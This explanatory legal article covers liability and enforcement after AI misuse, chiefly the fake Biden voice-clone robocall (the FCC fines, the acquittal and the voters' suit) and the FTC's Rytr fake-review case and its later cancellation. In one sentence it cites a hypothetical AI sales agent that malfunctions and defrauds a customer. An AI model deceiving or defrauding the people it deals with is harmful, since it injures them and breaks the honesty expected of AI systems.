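# Liability and enforcement after AI misuse: what has happened to model providers and others

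## What can the law do when an AI system is misused?

When someone uses an AI system to deceive, abuse, attack or plan violence, regulators, prosecutors and victims can take legal action against that person, and sometimes against the companies whose products helped. They mostly rely on laws older than the technology, such as rules about telephone calls, consumer-protection statutes, the common law of negligence and ordinary criminal codes. They have been testing these laws on generative AI since around January 2024, when New Hampshire voters received a robocall that used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice. By December 2026, the disputes had spread to faked nude images, suicides involving chatbots, planned violence and hacking.

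Fraud gives some sense of the scale of AI misuse. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025, the first to count AI-related scams separately, listed 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Older adults lost $352 million of that, as AARP notes, and the schemes included calls in which a scammer imitated the voice of a relative in distress. These figures count only complaints, so they leave out victims who didn't report the scam or didn't suspect that AI was involved.

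### The supply chain behind one phone call

In one such call, a woman hears a synthetic imitation of her grandson's voice saying that he has crashed a car and needs bail money within the hour. Her grandson is at work.

A model developer trained the speech model that produced the cloned voice. A deployer built a voice-cloning app on that model and sells it by subscription. (One company can be both developer and deployer, and "provider" covers whichever company puts the system on the market.) A host runs the app's servers, and an app store distributes it. The user is the scammer, who copied the grandson's voice from a clip on a social media platform. A telephone carrier delivered the call, and a payment firm moved the money. Together they make up the supply chain, which can also be shorter. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, the scammer can run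 the model at home, and there is no deployer or host to pursue.

Only the scammer meant harm, but scammers are hard to identify, often live abroad and may have spent the money. The companies involved are easier to find and have assets. They also had chances to stop the scam. The deployer could have required proof that the speaker consented to the cloning, the carrier could have checked where the call came from, and the payment firm could have held an unusual transfer. Most of the legal argument is about which of these steps a company was obliged to take.

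### Misuse and malfunction

*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) distinguishes misuse, where a system works as planned but serves malicious intentions, from cases where the system malfunctions or follows goals that people did not give it. The scam call is misuse under this definition because the app did what its makers built it to do. An example of a malfunction, from Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is a company's AI sales agent that goes wrong and defrauds a customer.

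Misuse by the user is harder to separate from a defect in the product when the system itself produces the unlawful content. An image generator that turns one typed sentence into a sexual picture of a real person has supplied nearly everything in the picture, whereas a word processor adds nothing to a threatening letter. The generator's maker will say that the user requested the picture, and the victim will say that a properly designed product would have blocked the request. Both can be right, in which case the same event is misuse by the user and arguably also a defect in the product.

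The law professor Eric Goldman has suggested that courts might treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators", a status without clear precedent, according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026). Jess Miers, a legal scholar also quoted there, finds it hard to justify liability when a user deliberately bypassed a company's reasonable safeguards. The dispute then becomes whether the safeguards were reasonable, a kind of question courts already decide in negligence cases.

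### Who can act, and what they must show

**Agency fines.** The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, can fine anyone it finds to have "willfully or repeatedly" broken the Communications Act or its own rules. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains these fines, which the FCC calls forfeitures. The FCC could fine the scammer who placed a call, or a carrier that neglected its own duties. In Britain, the regulator Ofcom can fine online services that fail in their duties under the Online Safety Act up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The European Commission can fine very large platforms under the Digital Services Act, which requires them to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

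**Consent orders.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices "unfair or deceptive" business practices in the US. The FTC (2025) calls a practice deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. It calls a practice unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. A company facing such a charge can sign a consent order without admitting liability. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of the ban on such practices, but each violation of a consent order can bring a civil penalty in federal court.

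**Suits by state attorneys general.** Private citizens cannot enforce the FTC Act, as *Statutory Authority and Laws Enforced* notes. But states have their own consumer-protection statutes, and a state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can sue under them. The attorney general typically has to show an unfair or deceptive practice affecting the state's residents, and can ask for penalties, refunds and a change of conduct.

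**Private tort claims.** A tort is a civil wrong for which a victim can claim compensation. To win a negligence claim, the grandmother would have to prove injury, duty, breach and causation, the four elements listed in UCLA School of Law's *Torts Overview* (2023). Product liability depends more on the product than on the company's conduct. She would need to show a defective design, a manufacturing fault, or a missing or ineffective warning, and most states recognise strict product liability claims, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026).

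Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically seen software as a service, and Ramakrishnan finds no state court that has clearly resolved the matter. In *AI Product Liability* (2026), the law firm K&L Gates still expects product liability to be a main legal framework for the next wave of AI lawsuits, partly because the European Union has revised its directive on defective products.

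**Injunctions and blocking orders.** An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. The FTC can seek one when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law or is about to, and states and private plaintiffs can seek them too. A blocking order instead requires third parties, such as internet providers, to cut off access to a site. It is useful mainly against operators who are abroad and ignore orders directed at them.

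**Criminal charges.** Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which for fraud includes proving an intent to defraud. The caller plainly had that intent, but the company that sold him the app probably did not. Dynamis LLP's *Federal Trade Commission* explains that the FTC cannot bring criminal charges itself but can refer fraud to the Department of Justice, and that its civil cases require only a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not).

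**Takedowns.** A host, platform or app store can remove content, an account or an entire app, on an authority's demand or because its own terms forbid the material. This is often the fastest remedy and may not require proof of a legal wrong. But it compensates nobody, and the operator can return under another name.

### From intent to strict liability

These instruments demand different degrees of fault, and a company can be blameless by one standard and liable by another.

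Intent is the most demanding standard. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled for the internet provider Cox, which Sony had sued over copyright infringement by Cox's customers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Court held that contributory infringement requires intent, which a plaintiff can show only if the provider induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. Inducing infringement means actively encouraging it through specific acts. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that a tailored service is one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use, and that "mere knowledge" that customers will infringe is not enough to show intent.

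The ruling covers only copyright, not fraud or faked images, but it helps show what an intent standard would mean for AI companies. Under such a standard, a company would be liable if it advertised its voice app as a way to fool people's relatives. The maker of an audiobook app would not be liable just for knowing that a few of its customers are crooks.

Knowledge is a less demanding standard than intent. Once the FTC has written a specific rule against a practice, it can seek civil penalties from a company that broke the rule if the company knew the practice was unlawful, or if the circumstances fairly imply that it knew. Negligence requires only a failure to take the care that a reasonable company would have taken, even without intent or knowledge. The FTC's definition of deception is hard to rank against these standards because it depends on the likely effect on consumers, so a company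 can deceive people without meaning to.

Under strict liability, companies pay for harm they cause even if they were careful. The law reserves it for certain settings, such as unusually dangerous activities and some product defects, and some scholars want to extend it to advanced AI. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability works badly for misuse. If a model taught programming so well that a novice could break into a crypto wallet, a general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft. Developers would then make their models refuse many requests that are nearly always innocent.

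Defenders of strict liability, including the law professor Gabriel Weil, answer that governments can subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan replies that even a heavily subsidised developer would have a strong reason to block any particular answer that might lead to a lawsuit. That seems right, but it is an argument against a general rule and does not exclude a narrow one for extreme dangers.

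### Duty, foreseeability and causation

A duty of care is a legal obligation to act with reasonable care towards others. Companies owe it to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, customers or not, and it already applies to frontier AI developers when their systems cause physical harm or property damage, according to Lawfare.

The grandmother may have no negligence claim against the app's maker, however careless it was, because she lost only money. Negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely economic or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances, and Ramakrishnan calls the resulting gap a "remedial black hole". This partly explains why regulators matter so much in fraud cases.

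Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable company would have expected that kind of harm. Courts consider foreseeability when deciding whether the company had a duty, and again when deciding causation. Most American courts accept that a company can be liable for carelessly enabling someone else's foreseeable wrongdoing, but they differ on how foreseeable it must be. They have also limited liability on policy grounds. For example, car dealers have no duty to check that their customers hold a driving licence, even though it is foreseeable that some do not.

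General-purpose models make this harder, because developers can foresee almost any misuse in outline but very few in detail. Some in the industry hold that the developer of a base model should carry no liability for misuse. Ramakrishnan calls that position indefensible but concedes that the proper extent of liability is unclear. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on autonomous AI agents, objects to the related defence that a harm was unforeseeable because the exact route to it was new or obscure, arguing that this defence puts responsibility in the wrong place.

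Causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and that the link between them is close enough for a court to count it. The app's maker could argue that the scammer would have used a rival app, or that his crime broke the link. Legal scholars writing about AI have largely avoided causation, in Lior's view because it is so hard to establish.

### What Section 230 protects

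Under Section 230, a US statute from 1996, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on a social network, the victim can generally sue the user but not the network. The protection does not cover content that the service helped to make, because the statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information (Justia, 2017).

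Many courts therefore ask whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with a case about Roommates.com. The site was protected for an open text box in which people described the roommate they wanted, even when the descriptions were discriminatory, but not for a search system it had designed to filter listings by sex and sexual orientation.

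AI output fits this scheme badly. One argument is that a chatbot produces sentences no one has written before, so its provider is at least partly their author. Another is that the model only recombines other people's text in response to a user's prompt, much as a search engine does with its snippets. In the scam call, the user may have typed every word, but the model made the voice that deceived the grandmother.

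Opinion leans against giving generative AI immunity under Section 230. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* recounts a Supreme Court hearing in which Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the immunity may not apply, because AI "generates poetry" and so goes beyond picking or analysing content. A commentator told Fortune (2025) that the chatbot company Character.AI had not raised Section 230 in a prominent lawsuit against it. Even when a company has no immunity, the plaintiff still has to prove the claim.

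### How to read a penalty

Headlines about fines can refer to different stages of enforcement. An FCC fine begins as a proposal, and the agency can issue an order only after the target has had a chance to respond. Even the order does not compel payment. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one on 4 June 2026 that the "only legal effect" of an FCC forfeiture order is to let the Department of Justice sue for the money. The Department may decide not to sue. If it sues, the target can have a full jury trial. The target owes nothing, and no interest builds up, until it loses at trial.

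The case behind that ruling went through nearly every stage, and an accurate news story about any one of them would soon have been out of date. In 2024 the FCC fined AT&T about $57 million over its handling of customers' location data. AT&T paid and appealed, an appeals court annulled the order, and the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court.

Settlements also need careful interpretation because the parties negotiate the sum, the company has usually admitted nothing, and no court has tested the facts. Part of the sum may be suspended if the defendant cannot pay, so the figure in a press release can be far larger than the amount collected.

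Investigations and allegations come before any of this. FTC investigations are normally confidential, and one that becomes public can still end without a charge. A complaint is one side's account. A judge who refuses to dismiss a lawsuit at the outset assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only that the plaintiff might win if they are, so the refusal is not a finding either.

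## Who was punished for the fake Biden robocall?

The FCC ordered Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the fake Biden robocall, to pay $6 million. Lingo Telecom, a carrier that put many of the calls onto the telephone network, agreed to pay $1 million. Kramer has said he won't pay. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of every criminal charge, though he later lost a civil suit. The FCC brought no case against the company whose software produced the voice.

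### From script to telephone

Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, a Democrat challenging Biden for the party's nomination, but Kramer and the campaign both said it had no part in the call. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer emailed a script on the morning of Saturday 20 January 2024 to an acquaintance who knew how to use AI tools. The acquaintance, a street magician from New Orleans, used software from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs and sent back two versions in under 80 minutes. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

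The cloned voice told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", although people who vote in a primary can still vote in the general election.

Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting, a company that runs robocall campaigns, and chose the false number that recipients would see on their phones. Displaying a false number is known as spoofing. The number belonged to Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the New Hampshire Democratic Party. She was leading an effort to get voters to write in Biden, who had not put his name on the state's ballot.

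Voice Broadcasting sent the calls through the equipment of Life Corporation, which was under the same ownership, and Life passed some of them to Lingo. 9,581 calls had gone out by 7:12 p.m. on Sunday, two days before the vote. The message gave Sullivan's number for people who wanted no more calls, and she had heard from 11 strangers by about eight o'clock.

The robocall was traceable because each company in the chain knew its own customer, though Kramer had told the magician that nobody could trace a spoofed call. By 31 January, an industry group that traces illegal calls had followed the call back to Lingo and Life, and Life then named Voice Broadcasting and Kramer. The magician went public on 23 February, and Kramer accepted responsibility three days later.

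| Who | Part in the call | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer | Wrote the script, chose the number, ordered the calls | $6 million FCC fine; acquittal on 22 criminal charges; civil judgment against him |
| The magician | Made the recording | No FCC case; not a defendant in the civil suit |
| ElevenLabs | Supplied the voice-cloning software | No FCC case; not a defendant in the civil suit |
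| Voice Broadcasting | Ran the calling campaign | No FCC fine; civil settlement with a compliance plan |
| Life Corporation | Supplied equipment and passed on calls | No FCC fine; same civil settlement |
| Lingo Telecom | Put 3,978 calls, by its first count, onto the network | $1 million FCC settlement with compliance duties; left the civil suit by agreement |

### A fine for a false number

The FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which prohibits causing a caller ID service to transmit misleading or inaccurate information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. A violation does not depend on the content of the call, so the FCC could have brought the same charge if Kramer had hired a human impressionist. The Act would not have applied if he had displayed his own number, however convincing the fake. *FCC Proposes Big Fines for Robocall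 Violations* (2024), by the law firm Cooley, notes that neither of the proposed fines rested on the AI voice.

The FCC still counted the AI against him, treating the cloned voice as one of several false statements that showed an intent to defraud and citing the misuse of AI as a reason for a higher penalty. To prove that intent, the agency had to show a false statement about something material, knowledge that it was false, and an intent to deceive. It did not have to show that any voter had believed the message or stayed home.

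The FCC found that Kramer had caused the calls, although he placed none of them himself. Its rule covers anyone who causes such calls "directly, or indirectly". Kramer gave Voice Broadcasting the recording, the list of voters, the start time and the number to display, and told it to play the message to both people and answering machines.

The FCC also cited a test it had set out in 2015 for a different law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), which restricts automated calls. Under that test, a person who is deeply enough involved in placing a call can "initiate" it without physically placing it. The FCC looks at all the circumstances, including how far the person wilfully enabled fraudulent spoofing.

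The FCC could have fined Kramer up to $14,067 for each spoofed call. It started from $1,000 per call, its usual figure in mass-spoofing cases, and doubled that because his conduct was intentional, egregious and substantially harmful. It fined him only for the 3,000 calls its staff had verified, which came to $6 million. At the same rate, fining him for all 9,581 calls would have come to about $19.2 million.

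Kramer confirmed receiving the proposed fine in May 2024 but never contested it, and the FCC adopted it unchanged in September. In June 2025 he told the Associated Press that he would not pay (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). Under the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on AT&T, he owes nothing unless the Department of Justice sues him and wins.

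### How Lingo vouched for the calls

Lingo's case concerned STIR/SHAKEN, a system for checking caller ID that the FCC has required most carriers to use on their internet-based networks since June 2021. The carrier that first puts a call onto the network attaches a digitally signed label, called an attestation, showing how much it knows about the caller. The recipient's carrier can use this label, along with other information, to decide whether to block the call or flag it as suspicious.

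There are three levels:

- **A (full):** the carrier can identify its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number on display.
- **B (partial):** the carrier can identify its customer but has not verified that link.
- **C (gateway):** the carrier has no relationship with the caller, as with many calls arriving from abroad.

Lingo gave an A to all 3,978 calls it first reported. It knew Life, which had been its customer for 16 years, but it had no evidence that Life or any of Life's clients had the right to use Sullivan's number, so the calls deserved a B at best on the definitions above. Lingo relied on a one-page form from July 2021, in which Life certified that it would identify its own customers and had a verified association with the numbers they used. The FCC held in its *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) that a carrier cannot meet its duty with a "generic,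 blanket, check-the-box" agreement that leaves all the checking to the customer.

Lingo changed its explanation, which did not help its case. In February 2024 it told the FCC that a switch had "inadvertently" signed the calls with an A. In March it said the A resulted from its normal policy.

Lingo had an arguable defence. The technical standard behind the system lists a "business agreement" as one way for a carrier to establish that a customer may use a number, and Lingo had a signed form. Brendan Carr, then one of the FCC's five commissioners, supported the proposed fine but warned against "rulemaking through enforcement", meaning that the agency should not invent a duty while punishing a company for breaching it. Lingo settled, so nobody ruled on whether the defence was valid.

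It is also unclear how much difference a correct rating would have made. The FCC argued at one point that proper checks would probably have exposed the hoax, and at another only that they could have limited its consequences. The second claim is easier to defend, because a lower rating would have made other carriers more likely to block or flag the calls but would not have stopped the calls automatically. Lingo also originated only about 42% of the calls, according to the FCC's figures.

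The FCC proposed a $2 million fine in May 2024, charging $1,000 for each of the 2,000 calls it had verified, with no increase or reduction. Three months later it settled for $1 million, which is about $251 for each of the 3,978 calls Lingo had reported.

Even that figure is uncertain. Shortly before the FCC published its proposal, Lingo reported that it had actually given an A to 13,235 calls displaying Sullivan's number, which would reduce the sum to about $76 a call. The FCC had no time to check the new count, which is hard to reconcile with the total of 9,581 that Life had supplied.

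The settlement was a consent order, or consent decree in the FCC's terms. The FCC's *Order* (2024) let Lingo pay in four instalments over a year, and Lingo admitted only the facts about how it had labelled the calls, and only for the purposes of FCC enforcement. It also accepted duties lasting three years:

- It may give an A only when it supplied the displayed number to the caller itself.
- It must collect and document the identity, address and line of business of customers who buy the type of connection that Life used, and confirm that no court or agency has ruled against them over robocalls.
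- It may not accept cryptocurrency, gift cards or cash as payment for carrying calls.
- It must appoint a compliance officer, train staff every year and report any breach within 15 days. The FCC can add a year to the order for each breach.

The first of these is probably the most useful, because it removes the judgement that Lingo got wrong. Sullivan's number could never have received an A-level attestation under it.

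The FCC had also threatened Lingo's business well before anyone calculated a penalty. On 6 February 2024, about two weeks after the calls, it demanded that Lingo stop originating illegal robocalls. It told every other US carrier that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic without liability if Lingo failed to act effectively within 48 hours. This was a serious threat because a carrier can't operate if no other carrier will connect to it.

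### Those the FCC left alone

When the FCC proposed the two fines, its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, said they concluded its investigation. That left four other parties involved in the robocall without an FCC penalty.

ElevenLabs appears in the FCC's order against Kramer only as the source of the software. The agency based this on an analysis by the firm Pindrop and an NBC News interview with the magician. The laws the FCC was enforcing are a poor fit for a company like ElevenLabs, which did not choose the false number and was not the carrier responsible for labelling the calls. Geoffrey Starks, another commissioner, said the scheme might have had less impact if Kramer had not been able to copy Biden's voice so easily. But neither rule in these cases required anyone to make copying a voice harder.

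The magician knew he was imitating Biden's voice, but Kramer said the magician did not know how Kramer would use the recording. Without that knowledge, it would be difficult to prove that the magician intended to defraud voters.

Voice Broadcasting and Life were much more directly involved in the calls. Kramer said the calling company had known nothing of his plan either. New Hampshire's Department of Justice and a task force of state attorneys general both demanded that Life stop, but only a private lawsuit tested the two companies' legal position in court.

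### The acquittal

New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with voter suppression, a felony, and with impersonating a candidate, a misdemeanour. A jury in Belknap County heard 11 counts of each in June 2025, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Each felony count carried up to seven years in prison.

Kramer admitted arranging the calls. He testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI and had thought of the calls as "my one good deed this year". His lawyers argued that the voter suppression law did not cover the primary, which they said was a meaningless straw poll because the Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the primary calendar. They also disputed the impersonation charges, because the message never gave Biden's name and he was not a declared candidate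 in that primary.

The jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts. Ramer writes that the jurors "apparently agreed" with the defence, but no one can tell from the verdict which argument persuaded them. Neither legal argument had anything to do with AI. A defendant who had used a human impressionist could have made both, so the verdict is weak evidence that criminal law cannot handle cloned voices.

### The voters' lawsuit

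The League of Women Voters, which encourages people to vote, sued in March 2024 together with its New Hampshire branch and three voters who received the call. The defendants were eventually Kramer, Lingo, Voice Broadcasting and Life. The plaintiffs relied on the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which bans attempts to intimidate voters, as well as on the TCPA and two New Hampshire laws about political calls.

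Voice Broadcasting and Life asked the court to dismiss the case, noting that all three voters had recognised the call as fake and voted anyway. Judge Steven McAuliffe refused in March 2025 because the Voting Rights Act forbids the attempt whether or not it succeeds (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, *Order*, 2025).

The companies also argued that no one had shown they knew what the message said. McAuliffe was unconvinced because Voice Broadcasting had suggested adding the sentence that told people how to opt out of future calls. In his view, this strongly implied that the company was familiar with the message and had noticed that it lacked opt-out instructions.

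McAuliffe then applied the 2015 test that the FCC had cited against Kramer to the companies that carried out Kramer's order. Under that test, a company that knowingly lets clients use its calling platform for unlawful purposes may count as having initiated the calls. The case came no closer than this to deciding when a company is liable for a customer's misuse. McAuliffe decided only that the claims could go ahead and made no finding against the companies.

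They never reached trial. Lingo left the case by agreement on the day of that ruling. According to the League of Women Voters' *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens* (2025), Voice Broadcasting and Life settled in May 2025, acknowledging that the robocall "had the potential to intimidate voters" and promising a compliance plan to keep such messages off their systems. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025), each side paid its own legal costs.

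Kramer never appeared in court, so the plaintiffs asked for a default judgment, in which a court treats the factual allegations as conceded. His acquittal did not help him because civil claims need only a preponderance of the evidence. In October 2025, Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc recommended ruling against him on all four claims and awarding $7,500 to each of the three voters. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) bases that sum on $500 under the TCPA and $2,000 under the two state laws, all tripled because he had acted knowingly. Saint-Marc treated the FCC's findings as persuasive evidence that he had acted knowingly, so the FCC's fine had some practical effect even though Kramer refused to pay it.

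She rejected the plaintiffs' request for an order simply telling Kramer to obey the law, because she considered such an order too vague. Instead, she listed specific acts to ban nationwide, such as making automated election calls with a recording that convincingly fakes someone's words without their consent. According to the League of Women Voters, the court then entered judgment on all four claims, awarded damages to the three voters and issued a permanent injunction.

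The League called the outcome a critical precedent, which seems overstated because nobody argued the other side. Saint-Marc also assumed, without deciding, that private plaintiffs can sue under the relevant section of the Voting Rights Act, a question on which courts disagree. McAuliffe's earlier ruling is probably more useful to future plaintiffs because the companies had contested it.

### The FCC's ruling on AI voices

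On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the calls, the FCC unanimously ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the TCPA, which already restricted calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". Callers who use such voices generally need the recipient's prior consent. State attorneys general can take action against violators, and recipients can claim $500 per violation, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful or knowing.

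Under the ruling, callers can still use AI voices with consent or under an exemption. Political calls to landlines are exempt from the consent requirement, but they must offer a working way to opt out. McAuliffe found that Sullivan's private number was not a working opt-out.

The ruling also mattered less to this case than its timing suggests. Kramer's message was a recording, so the TCPA's words "or prerecorded" covered it whether a person or a machine had produced the voice. The FCC also did not accuse Kramer or Lingo of breaking the TCPA, as Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) points out. The ruling matters more for AI systems that hold live conversations.

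Under Rosenworcel, the FCC then proposed two disclosure rules. One would have made callers announce an AI-generated voice at the start of a call, and the other would have made political advertisers on television and radio disclose their use of AI. As Rosenworcel described them, both proposals were aimed at the people using AI to reach the public, rather than at the companies that make voice-cloning tools. According to Ramer, the agency was still developing its AI rules when Donald Trump won the presidency in November 2024, and by June 2025 it was showing signs of shifting towards looser regulation.

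## Can a toolmaker be liable for its customers' deception?

The FCC took no action against the maker of the voice-cloning software used in the Biden robocall. In September 2024, however, the FTC accused Rytr, a small company whose AI writing assistant could draft product reviews, of giving customers the means to deceive shoppers. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the FTC banned it for 20 years from selling a review-writing service. A year later, under new leadership, the FTC concluded that the complaint had never described a breach of the law and cancelled the order.

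Even under the new FTC leadership's reading of the FTC Act, a toolmaker can be liable for its customers' deception. But the FTC has to find something deceptive in what the toolmaker supplied, or show that the toolmaker knew or had reason to know how its customers would use it.

### What Rytr sold

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Rytr offered 43 "use cases", including emails, blog posts and story plots, for $9 a month, or $29 for unlimited text. Rytr earned $3.8 million between June 2022 and May 2023. One of the use cases from April 2021 onward was "Testimonial & Review". The user picked a language, a tone such as "funny" or "critical" and a level of creativity, typed a few words, and received up to three drafts to copy.

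The drafts included details that the user had not supplied. When one user typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo", the tool wrote a review as a delighted owner whose dog was shedding less and had a shinier coat. When another user mentioned calling a nearby roofing company for an inspection, the tool wrote as a roofer who had used the company for more than two years.

Rytr's records showed that 24 subscribers had each generated over 10,000 reviews, 114 over 1,000 and 630 over 100. One subscriber generated more than 83,000 for packing and moving services. Another generated more than 39,200 in December 2022 for "replica" designer handbags and watches, which is over 1,260 a day. The FTC didn't give the total number of subscribers, so these figures don't show how common heavy use was. It also didn't identify any posted reviews.

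The case was one of five that the FTC announced on 25 September 2024 as Operation AI Comply. Three of the others involved business-opportunity schemes that promised easy money through AI, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. Rytr's case was unusual because the FTC did not accuse the company of making any false statements itself.

Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, Rytr paid nothing and neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It had to keep records, report on its compliance and stop selling any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as" generating reviews. That wording still allowed Rytr to sell a general writing assistant that would produce a review if a user asked for one.

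The Consumer Federation of America's *Coalition Submits Comments to FTC On Generative AI Fake Review Case* (2024) describes a different remedy, in which Rytr would restrict output when a prompt was clearly meant to produce reviews in bulk. The FTC declined the coalition's proposal, calling its own ban appropriately broad. The proposal seems better aimed at the problem, since a subscriber who wants 83,000 reviews can ask for them in an ordinary text box.

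### Giving others the means to deceive

The FTC's first theory was "means and instrumentalities", under which a company breaks consumer law by supplying others with the tools to deceive. The theory dates to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that falsely labelled its goods as wool. The company argued that it had deceived nobody because the shops that bought the goods knew the labels were false, but the Court held it responsible for giving the shops the means to defraud their customers.

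Under this theory, the FTC can act against a company that never deals with consumers, but it must still show something about that company's own conduct or knowledge. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, which cancelled the ban in December 2025, the FTC recognised at least three situations in which the theory may apply.

| What the FTC must show | Older example | Why the FTC now thinks Rytr doesn't fit |
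|---|---|---|
| The supplier provided deceptive marketing material, which sellers used on consumers | A supplier gave shops a deceptive list price, and they repeated it | Rytr wrote no such material itself, though customers might have used its tool to do so |
| The product is inherently deceptive | Companies made punch boards for shops to use in illegal lotteries | The tool could draft an honest review |
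| The supplier knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use the product to break the FTC Act | A clockmaker licensed its famous name to a firm that it knew was passing off other clocks as the clockmaker's | The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew or should have known of any deceptive use |

The complaint came closest to the second situation. The FTC alleged that the review feature had little or no legitimate use. Andrew Ferguson, one of two Republican commissioners who voted against the case, conceded that he might have supported it if that were true, but he found no facts in the complaint to back up the allegation (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2024).

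An argument based on Rytr's knowledge was more promising, but the FTC barely tried it. The agency reported the huge numbers of reviews but did not allege that Rytr knew, or should have known, what they were for. The omission is odd because the FTC had recently dealt with the same problem in a new rule against impersonating businesses and government. Early in 2024, it dropped the rule's means-and-instrumentalities clause after commenters warned that the clause would make unwitting suppliers strictly liable. It then proposed a version covering only suppliers that knew or had reason to know of the impersonation.

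The law firm Kelley Drye also thought the pleading unusual. Its *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position* explains that the FTC typically brings this kind of charge alongside another alleging an underlying deception, which in Rytr's case would have been a customer posting a fake review.

"Reason to know" is still easier to prove than the intent required by the Supreme Court's copyright ruling for the internet provider Cox. A toolmaker facing an FTC case might now ask a court to require intent there too. Ferguson drew on copyright law in his dissent, citing the Supreme Court's decision that Sony could sell video recorders because they were capable of substantial lawful use. But the FTC Act and the Copyright Act are different statutes, and a court could keep the older "reason to know" standard.

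### The unfairness test

The FTC's second theory required the agency to establish all three parts of the test for an unfair practice, but it did not depend on any deception by Rytr or its customers.

The FTC argued that fake reviews cause substantial injury because they lead shoppers to waste money and honest businesses to lose sales. Melissa Holyoak, the other dissenting commissioner, replied that the agency was speculating because it had no evidence that anyone had posted a draft, let alone an unedited one (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, 2024).

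The statute covers injury that is only likely, so the FTC did not strictly need evidence that a review had been posted. It is also hard to think what a subscriber would do with tens of thousands of reviews of moving companies except post them. But the agency had some of the generated text, since it quoted several drafts. Investigators could have searched for matches online, but the FTC did not mention such a search in its complaint.

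The FTC argued that shoppers could not reasonably avoid the harm because the reviews looked real. Neither Holyoak nor the FTC, in its later order, disputed this.

The complaint was weakest in claiming that the harm was **not outweighed by benefits**. The FTC asserted that the service had no legitimate benefits, without weighing any. Holyoak suggested several: the tool saved time, and it might have helped people write reviews they would otherwise not have written. Even an invented detail could be useful. A dog owner who reads in a draft that the shampoo reduced shedding may remember that their dog now sheds more, and correct the draft.

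She also pointed out that Rytr did not sell unlimited reviews separately. The $29 plan included unlimited text for all 43 uses, so it was poor evidence that Rytr intended to serve people who wanted thousands of reviews.

The benefits Holyoak describes are plausible for someone writing one review, but they have little to do with the subscriber who generated 83,000 reviews. To weigh the benefits against the harms properly, both sides would have needed to know how many customers were of each kind, and neither had that figure.

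### Why the FTC reversed itself

The Commission had approved the final order 3-2 on 16 December 2024, when Lina Khan was chair. By December 2025 it had only two members. Ferguson, now chairman, and Mark Meador voted 2-0 to set the order aside, with Rytr's consent.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to re-examine its final orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* identifies the Rytr decision as the agency's first action to carry out the plan.

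The FTC reasoned that the complaint did not describe a violation under either theory, that an order correcting no violation gives consumers no benefit, and that such an order therefore unduly burdens innovation and is against the public interest. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the first claim, which closely follows the two dissents. The FTC offered no evidence of an actual burden on Rytr or anyone else, and Holyoak had noted in September 2024 that the company had already stopped offering the feature.

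The agency also considered only the text of the complaint. It did not find that Rytr's customers had behaved honestly, or that a better-prepared case would have failed.

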